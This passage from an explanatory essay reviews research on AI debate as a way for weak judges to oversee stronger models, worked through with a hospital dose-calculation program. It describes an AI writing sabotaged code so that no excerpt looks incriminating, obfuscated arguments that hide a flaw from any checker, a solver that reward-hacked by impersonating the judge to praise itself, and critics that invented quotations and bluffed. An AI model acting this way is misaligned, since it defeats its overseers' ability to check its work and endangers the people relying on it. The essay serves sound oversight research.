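The models in the experiment are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Newer models may do much better, especially if they reason before they answer. Some evidence suggests that the problem persists, though it concerns a different fault. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines AI systems that turn hearsay into fact when they save notes for later use. A language model judged whether each note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. Its explanations show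 that it checked that the main claim was still there but overlooked the missing sign of doubt. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the larger Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The paper tried only one set of instructions, and better ones might help.

### Debates over a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates in which the judge saw only short excerpts of a story. The stories were science fiction, about 28,000 characters long, with questions that readers had found hard to answer quickly. Two people who could read the whole story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent them. The judge decided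 when to stop the debate and choose an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, which Michael and colleagues call *consultancy*. Judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate and consultancy, partly because GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated quotations.

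Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used stories from the same collection and marked genuine quotations in a similar way. Each debate had three rounds, and a language model picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments for each turn. The table gives the percentage of right answers in both experiments.

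| Experiment | Judge alone, without the story | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and AI judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

AI judges that could read the whole story were right 92.5 per cent of the time, so judges in the debates lost some accuracy by relying on excerpts and arguments.

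Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On these tasks, judges did better with debate than when they answered without the article, but worse than when they could read it. In the other six, which included mathematics and logic, the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, and weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time.

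This matters for the hospital because the pharmacist has no time to read 200 files and wouldn't understand the code if she did. Debates about hidden stories test only the first problem, since a judge who sees the right passage of a story can understand it. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism of the earlier experiments, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats it. The 2026 study gives its judges questions in a field they don't know and uses more than one method to make the debaters stronger than the judge.

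### Whether one quotation was enough

Michael and colleagues tried to prevent debaters from winning with a single quotation, because questions that one quotation could settle would not test whether judges can assess combinations of passages. They kept only questions about the stories that earlier readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. Judges saw about 3.5 per cent of the story on average, roughly 970 characters, or about four quotations of the maximum length.

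This suggests, but doesn't prove, that judges often had to combine several excerpts. The necessary context may have been a single paragraph too long to quote at once, which is easier to handle than two facts from opposite ends of a story. The overall accuracy figures from Khan and colleagues don't separate questions that one passage could settle from those that needed several, and neither do the figures from Kenton and colleagues for each type of task.

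The judges read the whole debate before deciding, rather than ruling on one excerpt at a time. Michael and colleagues also listed all the quotations in a panel beside the debate, in the order they appear in the story, which they say helped judges see how the quotations fitted together. For the dose program, such a panel would show "stores the weight as typed, in pounds" above "multiplies the weight by 10 mg per kilogram". The limit applies to judges who see only single pieces, so the good results here don't contradict it. They suggest that a judge can do well with a small part of a long text when debaters choose the excerpts and she sees them together.

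In 46 per cent of the debates that ended with the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. Some debates had both problems. An accuser of the dose program could likewise fail to find the mismatch, or could point it out to a pharmacist who doesn't see why it matters.

### A dishonest debater and a dishonest author

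These debates do test one kind of dishonesty, because half the debaters were defending a wrong answer and could choose quotations to make it look right. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is encouraging for debates about AI output, where a defender may also be highly persuasive.

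But the stories' writers had no interest in deceiving the judge. In sabotage, the AI that writes the output can prepare it for the debate. It can give every file an innocent explanation, avoid naming units, and put the weight form far from the dose formula. The honest debaters in the story experiments never faced a text written to contain no incriminating passage.

None of these three experiments asked whether an output was harmful, so none tested harm that needs several pieces. The four versions of the dose program show how such a test could work. If all four are equally common, neither word counts nor a judge who sees only one file could do better than guessing, so any success would have to come from combining the files. One group of judges could rule on each excerpt separately and another on both excerpts together, with the same debaters and quotations. Testing sabotage would also require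 another set of programs, written by an AI trying to get the error past the judge.

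## The debater lays out how the pieces combine

When the harm comes from how the pieces combine, the accuser can present a *composition chain*, an ordered list of quoted pieces with the connections that lead from them to the harm. Each step in the chain is a *link*, stated so that the judge can check it separately. The chain is a strict form of the summary that Irving and colleagues proposed.

The debate runs as follows:

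1. The accuser states the harm as something a person could observe, such as "a child who weighs 44 pounds gets 440 mg instead of 200 mg".
2. The accuser quotes each piece that contributes, explains what it does, and explains how its result reaches the next piece.
3. The defender attacks one link, or argues that the links don't add up to the harm.
4. If the defender has attacked a link, the judge decides whether that link is true.
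5. The judge decides separately whether the links together imply the harm.

The judge still sees only short excerpts, but she now checks what each one does rather than whether it is harmful. The dose formula isn't harmful on its own, but she can confirm that it multiplies the stored weight by a dose per kilogram, which is useful once she knows that the weight is in pounds. Hu and Wang's limit on judging single pieces doesn't apply to her final decision, because she sees all the links when she makes it.

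The chain also makes it harder to defend a dangerous program. Write $L_1, \ldots, L_n$ for the links and $H$ for the harm. If

$$L_1 \text{ and } L_2 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } L_n \text{ together imply } H,$$

then $H$ can only be false if at least one link is false. A defender who calls the dose program safe now has to deny a particular link or deny that the harm follows, and the judge can examine either denial. This restores what made the debate about prime numbers work: a false answer requires a false step.

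The defender needs to attack only one link, because the chain fails if any link is false. They can pick the weakest one, and the judge settles one dispute instead of five.

### Five links to an overdose

For the dose program, the accuser could present this chain:

| Link | What the accuser shows the judge |
|---|---|
| The stored number is in pounds. | The line that saves what the nurse types, and the record of a five-year-old with the weight "44" |
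| The form passes it on as it stands. | The line that saves the number as "weight", and the line in the dose formula that reads "weight" |
| The formula multiplies it by a per-kilogram dose. | The multiplication by 10, and the drug's label, which gives 10 mg per kilogram |
| The limit does not stop 440 mg. | The line that blocks doses above 1,000 mg |
| Nothing in between converts it. | No line to quote |

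The pharmacist can't program, but she knows that five-year-olds rarely weigh 44 kg. She can also see that two lines use the same name, and she can compare 440 with 1,000. To decide whether the harm follows, she converts the weight to kilograms, compares the right dose with the program's, and uses her own expertise to judge whether 440 mg endangers a 20 kg child.

The judge has to ask whether the harm follows from the links, even if the defender never raises the question, because an accuser can leave out a link. The first four links in the table could all be true of a sound program that converts the weight in another file, and a judge who checked only those four would condemn that program.

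The accuser's wording of a link also matters. Suppose the accuser writes "the limit is 1,000 mg" and the limit turns out to be 900 mg. The defender has refuted the link, but the child still gets 440 mg. If the accuser had written "the limit does not stop 440 mg", the link would still be true with the corrected limit.

### Proving that a conversion is missing

The accuser asserts that nothing in the program converts the weight. To prove this directly, the accuser would have to show the judge the other 197 files, and the judge has no time to read them. But if the claim is false, the defender can refute it by quoting a single line that divides the weight by 2.2, so the judge gives the defender a chance to do so. The defender has the whole program and will lose without a conversion, so a capable defender will quote one if it exists.

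Suppose the defender quotes a function that converts pounds to kilograms. The accuser may answer that only the growth chart uses it. The defender can refute that too, by quoting just the line where the dose calculation calls the function. If the defender can't quote such a line, the accusation stands.

A defender's failure to find a conversion is good evidence that there is none only if the defender can search 200 files and wants to win, and even then it isn't proof. A weak defender could overlook a conversion, and the judge would then reject a sound program. Where the hospital can run the software, it should enter 44 in a test copy and read off the dose. But nobody can rerun a record of past actions, and a saboteur can make the harm depend on conditions that a test doesn't meet.

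### Narrowing a large code change to one fact

Sometimes the judge can't tell whether a link holds, even with the quoted lines. The debaters can then divide it into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one she can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work when one AI writes a large *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared program, and a second AI reviews it.

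The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder goes through the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer points to one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code written by someone else), and says that the library doesn't do what the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that production runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and she can do that without reading the pull request.

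This fault resembles the one in the dose program. The coder's function suits the library described in the documentation, and the installed library may work exactly as its makers intended, but the function doesn't match the installed library. Brown-Cohen and colleagues invented the example to explain the idea, though, and their reviewer already knows which input to complain about, while finding that input may be the hardest part of a real debate.

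They contrast this narrowing with an earlier method, in which a debater writes out the full argument in advance. For a pull request, the coder would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. An accuser with a composition chain has less to write, because they only have to show one harmful route through the program, whereas the coder has to show that every route is safe. In the dose program, describing the harmful route takes three quoted files and one claim about the rest. Longer chains are riskier, since they may contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

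### Misleading order and small amounts

A chain can also expose a true report that misleads through its order, but then some links have to be about time. Against a report that makes the hospital believe somebody tested the new weight form, the accuser could argue:

- The test log dates the test to 3 March.
- The change record dates the new form to 10 March.
- The report reads as if the test came after the replacement.
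- Nobody tested the calculator again after 10 March.

The judge can compare the dates herself. She can also check how the report reads, because she knows what she took from it. The defender can refute the claim about later tests by producing one test, and the claim about the missing conversion works the same way. The accuser can tell the judge which pair of events matters, whereas a score such as DoveScore doesn't identify that pair.

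The dates must come from records that the AI could not alter. If the AI's report is the only account of what happened, the accuser has nothing to check it against.

The click farm needs a different kind of link. The accuser can't usefully quote 50,000 clicks, and a few of them look innocent, so one link has to be a count: "the record contains 50,000 clicks on the same advertisement". The judge can check this by sampling. The accuser lists the clicks by their line numbers in the record, in ascending order so that no click appears twice. The judge, not a debater, then picks 100 entries at random and looks them up. If a tenth or more of the entries were false, the chance of finding 100 genuine ones would be at most

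$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003.$$

If all 100 are genuine, she can safely accept that the record holds more than 45,000 such clicks. An approximate number is enough, since 45,000 clicks would be as suspicious as 50,000. If the exact number mattered, the debaters could repeatedly halve the disputed range, as in the debate about primes, which would take about 16 rounds for a record of 60,000 actions.

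Once the debater has established the count, the judge can weigh one large fact instead of adding up thousands of small ones. She still can't conclude that there was fraud, because a company testing its own website may also want 50,000 clicks. The debater's argument needs further steps to show that an advertiser pays for each click and that the user collects the money.

### Imagined dangers and the burden of proof

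An accuser can build a chain from genuine quotations and still describe a harm that will never happen. Almost any code is unsafe in some imagined context, as Risse and colleagues found with functions labelled secure. For example, if a hospital weighs children in kilograms, an accuser could quote only real lines and still say that a nurse *might* type pounds.

The accuser therefore has to show that the dangerous context exists in this hospital. In the dose program, the accuser can do this by pointing to the five-year-old's record. Such evidence is often outside the output, so the judge may have to ask a nurse or look at the scales. The harm can also be rare. If a few nurses come from a hospital that uses pounds, the accuser can claim an occasional overdose, but needs evidence that such mistakes happen.

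A fair rule for the burden of proof is that whoever claims something exists has to produce it. Applied to the defender's likely replies, it gives:

| Defender's reply | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| "Nurses here type kilograms." | The accuser must show that they type pounds. |
| "Another file converts the weight." | The defender must quote the conversion and show that the dose calculation uses it. |
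| "A pharmacist checks every dose." | The defender must show that this check takes place and would catch 440 mg. |
| "Each file does its own job correctly." | Neither side has anything to prove, because this contradicts no link. |

Some disputes will stay open because neither side can produce the evidence to settle them. The hospital may then want to be cautious. If approving a dangerous program is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, it should reject any program with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm. But if accusers won debates whenever the chance of harm was above 10 per cent, training would teach them to accuse nearly everything. The hospital can avoid this by holding back the program without declaring the accuser the winner.

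### When a critic's objection helps the judge

In the experiments closest to this procedure, critics point to a specific flaw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve a problem and a copy of that AI, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic's job was to help it check them, not to reveal hidden text.

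For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the solver defend its own solution. The solver never had to argue for an answer it judged wrong, so this comparison is fairer than the earlier consultancies. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for wrong ones. They also had an AI reviewer read correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything for itself.

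| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Right verdicts with a check, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grids | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | grids | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

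The two smallest gains could be due to chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, wrongly approved solutions fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all cases.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed, so we can't tell from the results which matters more. The conclusion also rests on only five pairings.

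In one programming task, a critic's objection changed the judge's verdict. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of $n$ points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, but the program refused only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the task, added one trivial case, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out independently and ran a test that neither debater had used, asking for three points and a total of 3. The program accepted the request but built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

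The pharmacist could do the same with the dose program. Once she hears that the formula treats pounds as kilograms, she can predict that the program will give 660 mg for a 66-pound child, who should get about 300 mg, and then enter that weight to check.

### When pointing fails

Other debates failed in ways that matter for composition chains. In one, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the code had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence. The code had no such special case, so the judge had in effect made up the missing conversion. The rule that whoever claims a line exists must quote it should therefore also apply to the judge.

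In another debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and reported a wrong result. When the solver pointed to the skipped line, the critic repeated the same account. An accuser who uses only genuine quotations could likewise follow the weight from the form to the formula and skip the line that converts it. The defender can quote that line, but this protects a sound program only if the judge looks at it. A third critic misread a 6 in a grid as a 7. Software that checks quotations, as in the debates about stories, would catch that misreading.

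False objections were common in the programming tasks. Critics objected in 18 to 33 per cent of the debates and attacked a correct program in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent, so between 15 and 33 per cent of their objections were false. On the grid puzzles, at most about 8 per cent of objections were false. Elasky and colleagues suspect that critics can easily make a wrong account of what code does sound plausible to a judge who can't run it. They recommend rewarding critics for objections that someone can test, such as an input on which the program fails, and for saying which premise would change the verdict, both of which a composition chain requires.

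Their results also show that making the judge find the proof is risky. The original instructions told judges to reject a program only if they had a specific input that made it fail. In one debate, both debaters rightly called a program correct, but the judge claimed to find a bug that the line above it ruled out. Elasky and colleagues then removed this instruction and three others that urged scepticism. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.77, and the score with a critic barely changed. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form the software couldn't read. It is probably safer to make the accuser name the input, such as 44, and have the judge only check it.

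Further exchanges after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with or without those exchanges in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. But these judges could examine the whole solution, whereas a pharmacist who can't search 200 files depends on the defender's reply to learn whether a conversion exists.

### What critics learn from winning

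An AI trained as an accuser learns to do whatever wins debates, which may not be to make accurate accusations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The solver's reward increased with its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received the rest of the reward. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic.

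The solver without a critic soon learned *reward hacking*, winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of solving the problem. It pretended to be the judge in its output and praised its own solution. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, accuracy held up as training continued and peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

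The critics could settle a case by pointing to one step. In one problem, a solver showed that the sum of three positive numbers was at least about 3.62, then based its answer on a sum of exactly that size. The critic objected that no such numbers exist. The judge checked and found that the numbers would have to be equal and, since they also had to multiply to 1, would add up to 3 rather than 3.62. In another problem, a critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself about a special case. The judge worked through the case and rejected the objection.

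But critics also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely did. When the judge couldn't reason at length, they invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this weak judge more reliable, though it hadn't helped the stronger judge. This supports letting the defender reply when the judge can't check much alone.

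In early trials without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critics to between 50 and 150 words, and concede that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. This is a particular problem for composition chains. The five links about the dose program would fit into 150 words only with very short quotations, and a chain of 20 links would not fit at all. A separate limit for each link might work better, but an accuser could then gain space by adding links.

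### From true links to a verdict

A judge who is right about every link still has to decide what the links mean together. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people on a similar task in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions to stick to the facts of the story, so they disagreed mainly about what the facts meant.

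In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias. It repeated an early claim to fix it in the reader's mind, argued at greater length, used legal or technical jargon, or slipped in a fallacy. Taken together, these techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show an effect for any single technique. Liu and colleagues had also kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, though training an AI to win debates would also select for effective rhetoric.

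Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole difference. The same side always spoke first in any one story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

The dose program leaves less room for this kind of influence than the click farm does, because its last step is arithmetic. In the click farm, the judge has to infer a purpose from a count and a payment, much as a reader infers guilt from clues. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. People with better judgment may pay more attention to such evidence anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that directing people to it would help.

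Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from the courts, so that debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide. A composition chain could serve as such a checklist. The pharmacist would mark each link as true, false or unsettled, and only then write down the dose that follows from the true ones. Liu and colleagues did not test checklists, so it is unknown whether using one would make her less easily swayed by rhetoric.

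## When a chain is too long or its flaw cannot be found

A composition chain is a fair test of a sound program only if the defender can find the false link in a false accusation. That is easy when the chain has five short links. A chain through a larger program could have fifty, and the defender might be sure that one is false without knowing which. Researchers call an argument *obfuscated* when it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it is there.

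### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem in debates where people argued about physics questions. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that their opponents couldn't find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, so we don't know how many of the flaws a fresh reader would have found.

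Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors other than 1 and itself. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that there are none below some number X and none from X up. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent has no known way to reliably tell which. Anyone who always could would be able to factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could find the false claim because he could count the primes in each half.

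Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why the factors are hard to find. In other fields, the honest debater may have only an intuition, built up from many examples, that the opponent's argument is wrong, and the judge can't check that intuition.

The trick also works in a more general form. To defend a false conclusion, a debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, my conclusion follows". Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Splitting each claim again in the same way gives four claims, then eight, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

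An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step being right, so a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step in the honest argument is right and nearly every step in the obfuscated one is too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. That requires either a short argument or one so robust that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are.

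### False accusations and false assurances

Either side in a debate about the dose program could use an obfuscated argument. Suppose the program is sound, but an accuser claims that it overdoses children whose records come from another hospital. The accuser's chain has 60 links, tracing a child's weight through importing, merging and rounding. The defender knows such programs well and is confident that this one is safe, but each link looks plausible. If the defender must name the false link to win, the hospital will reject a sound program.

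A defender can protect a harmful program in the same way. Suppose the AI wrote 200 files without ever stating a unit, and both debaters are nearly certain from experience that such a program contains a unit error. The defender claims there is no such error within the files about patients, none within the files about drugs, and none between the two groups. The accuser can't say which of these claims is false. If the accuser loses for that reason, the hospital approves a harmful program.

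Barnes and Christiano also encountered a version of locally benign harm, and this one they could remedy. Some debaters made claims that were all correct but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to dispute a single claim and had no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the claims support, so that the honest debater could dispute that instead. In a composition chain, the judge's separate decision on whether the links add up to harm serves the same purpose.

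Another of their remedies, *cross-examination*, deals with words that change their meaning during a debate. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy isn't told which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. An accuser could ask a copy of the defender what unit the stored weight is in. If the copy were told the current topic, it could answer "pounds" for the weight form and "kilograms" for the dose formula. Without that information, it has to pick one unit, and either answer exposes the mismatch. But cross-examination helps only an accuser who knows what to ask, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

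### How doubt grows along a chain

Even without a dishonest debater, a long chain is weaker than its links. If the judge is 95 per cent sure of each of five links, and her errors on different links are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77,$$

or 77 per cent. With ten links it is 60 per cent. If her errors are not independent, the figure for five links can lie anywhere between 75 and 95 per cent, and for ten links between 50 and 95 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of a chain of five independent links, she would have to be 99 per cent sure of each.

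Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments, which reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

This matters less for accusations of harm than for assurances of safety. A hospital that holds back any program with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm would act on an accusation that rests on 44 independent links, each 95 per cent likely to be true, because the chance that all of them are true is 10.5 per cent. But if an assurance of safety rests on 200 independent claims, one for each file, the judge would have to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each claim to be 90 per cent sure that all of them are true.

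### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate, *prover-estimator debate*, in which nobody has to locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each part of it is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
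2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims. A rule agreed in advance determines how the answers to these settle the larger claim.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
5. Software compares these probabilities with his earlier number. Alice gains if he has contradicted himself in the direction she named, and loses if the contradiction goes the other way.
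6. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that claim.
7. Once a claim is small enough, the judge decides it. Alice then gains or loses depending on whether Bob's last number was wrong in the direction she named.

In earlier forms of debate, the opponent chose which claim to pursue and so had to know where the flaw was. Here Alice chooses, and she is rewarded only if she can point to a claim Bob has misjudged.

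Suppose the accuser of the dose program plays Alice, and Bob puts the chance of an overdose at only 10 per cent. Alice says this is too low and presents her five links. To be consistent, Bob must give at least a 90 per cent chance that one or more links are false, so his doubts about the five must add up to at least 90 per cent. He must therefore doubt at least one link by 18 per cent or more. Alice chooses that link, the judge finds it true, and Bob is penalised for his doubt. If he instead admits that the links are probably all true, he contradicts his first estimate and is penalised for that.

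Suppose Alice has an obfuscated argument with 100 links, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can fairly estimate that each link has a 1 per cent chance of being false. Whichever link Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1 per cent and she gains almost nothing. If she splits that link into another 100 claims and hides a flaw among them in the same way, his error shrinks to 0.01 per cent.

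### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

An honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend too delicately on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split *stable* if small errors in the smaller claims cause only a small error in the larger one. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

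$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The five links have $\rho = 5$, so Bob's 90 per cent error about the overdose forced an error of at least 18 per cent about some link. If a true chain had 100 links, he could spread the same error across them so that no link was off by more than 0.9 per cent, and an honest Alice would have only small errors to point to.

The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in this definition that had undermined the main theorem. The definition had limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance that the formula expects kilograms given that the form stores pounds. It now limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, meaning the chance that each claim is true when taken by itself.

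The corrected theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her splits are stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, however Bob plays, where $d$ is the number of times the debate narrows to a smaller claim. If she sometimes lies, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to about

$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

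even when her arguments are obfuscated. Lying therefore lowers her average reward, and training should teach her to answer correctly on all but a small share of questions.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each split is small. The bound on his computation grows in proportion to $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims per split. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 32,768 for five claims and more than a billion billion for 20. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

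If Alice knows only delicate arguments for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this errs on the side of safety, because the rules provide no way to tell a delicate true argument from an obfuscated false one. For the hospital, whether this is safe depends on whether Alice defends or accuses the program. If she defends it and her argument fails, the hospital doesn't use the program. If she accuses it and her failure counts as a verdict of "safe", the hospital approves a harmful program because the true explanation of the harm was too long. A failed accusation should therefore not count as assurance that the program is safe.

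### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed the mistake in the theorem, went on to design a simpler debate together with Brown-Cohen. It appears in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a paper by a different group from the Li and colleagues who gave code models the surrounding code. In this debate, Bob doesn't estimate whether any claim is true. He looks only at how Alice's argument fits together:

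1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. She loses at once if her answers don't support her original claim.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers would reverse her conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with a higher chance for claims that matter more, and the debate continues with it.
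4. After $d$ rounds the judge checks the claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it was right, and Bob wins if it was wrong.

Li and colleagues explain the calculation with a claim that holds if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 90 papers and Alice says that 60 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 45 papers really support it, so she must have lied about at least 15 of the 60. Bob picks one of the 60 at random and has at least a

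$$\frac{15}{60} = \frac{1}{4}$$

chance of catching a lie. The sensitivity of her argument, written $\rho$, is 4. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single lie is enough to reverse the majority. Bob then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so $\rho$ is 50, and under a lower limit she loses without anyone checking a paper.

For other rules, Bob gives each smaller claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total that achieves this is the *fractional block sensitivity*:

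$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every set } B \text{ of errors that reverses the conclusion.}$$

Bob picks one claim at random, choosing claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, where $t_i$ is the claim's weight and $\rho$ is the total weight of all the claims. This is the same $\rho$ as in the corrected definition of stability. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob's chance of picking one is at least $1/\rho$. In the example of the 60 papers, each has a weight of 1/15, so $\rho = 4$.

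Bob has to pick a lie in every round, so a full debate of $d$ rounds exposes a false claim with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate about 300 times raises it to 99 per cent. If each split had 90 claims, checking everything would require judging 729,000 claims at the bottom level.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about the bottom claims only by asking for verdicts on them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the bottom claims are all different, such a method needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ verdicts, or 52 in this example, to be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. The count includes claims that Bob checks himself. Debate can therefore still save the judge's time if a debater has already searched the output and found the flaw, as the accuser has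 in the dose program.

The new debate's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it covers each question separately. An honest Alice who has a sufficiently robust argument always wins, and a lying Alice faces the same minimum chance of exposure whatever she tries. Each debater does best by being honest, however the other plays. But the new debate accepts the same kind of argument as prover-estimator debate, so an honest Alice still loses if her only argument is not robust enough.

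### Why accusing is cheaper than assuring

Neither paper calculates $\rho$ for a composition chain or for an assurance that a program is safe, but the formula applies directly to the dose program. When a conclusion requires all $n$ claims to be true, one error is enough to reverse it, so every claim needs a weight of 1 and $\rho = n$. The five-link chain has $\rho = 5$.

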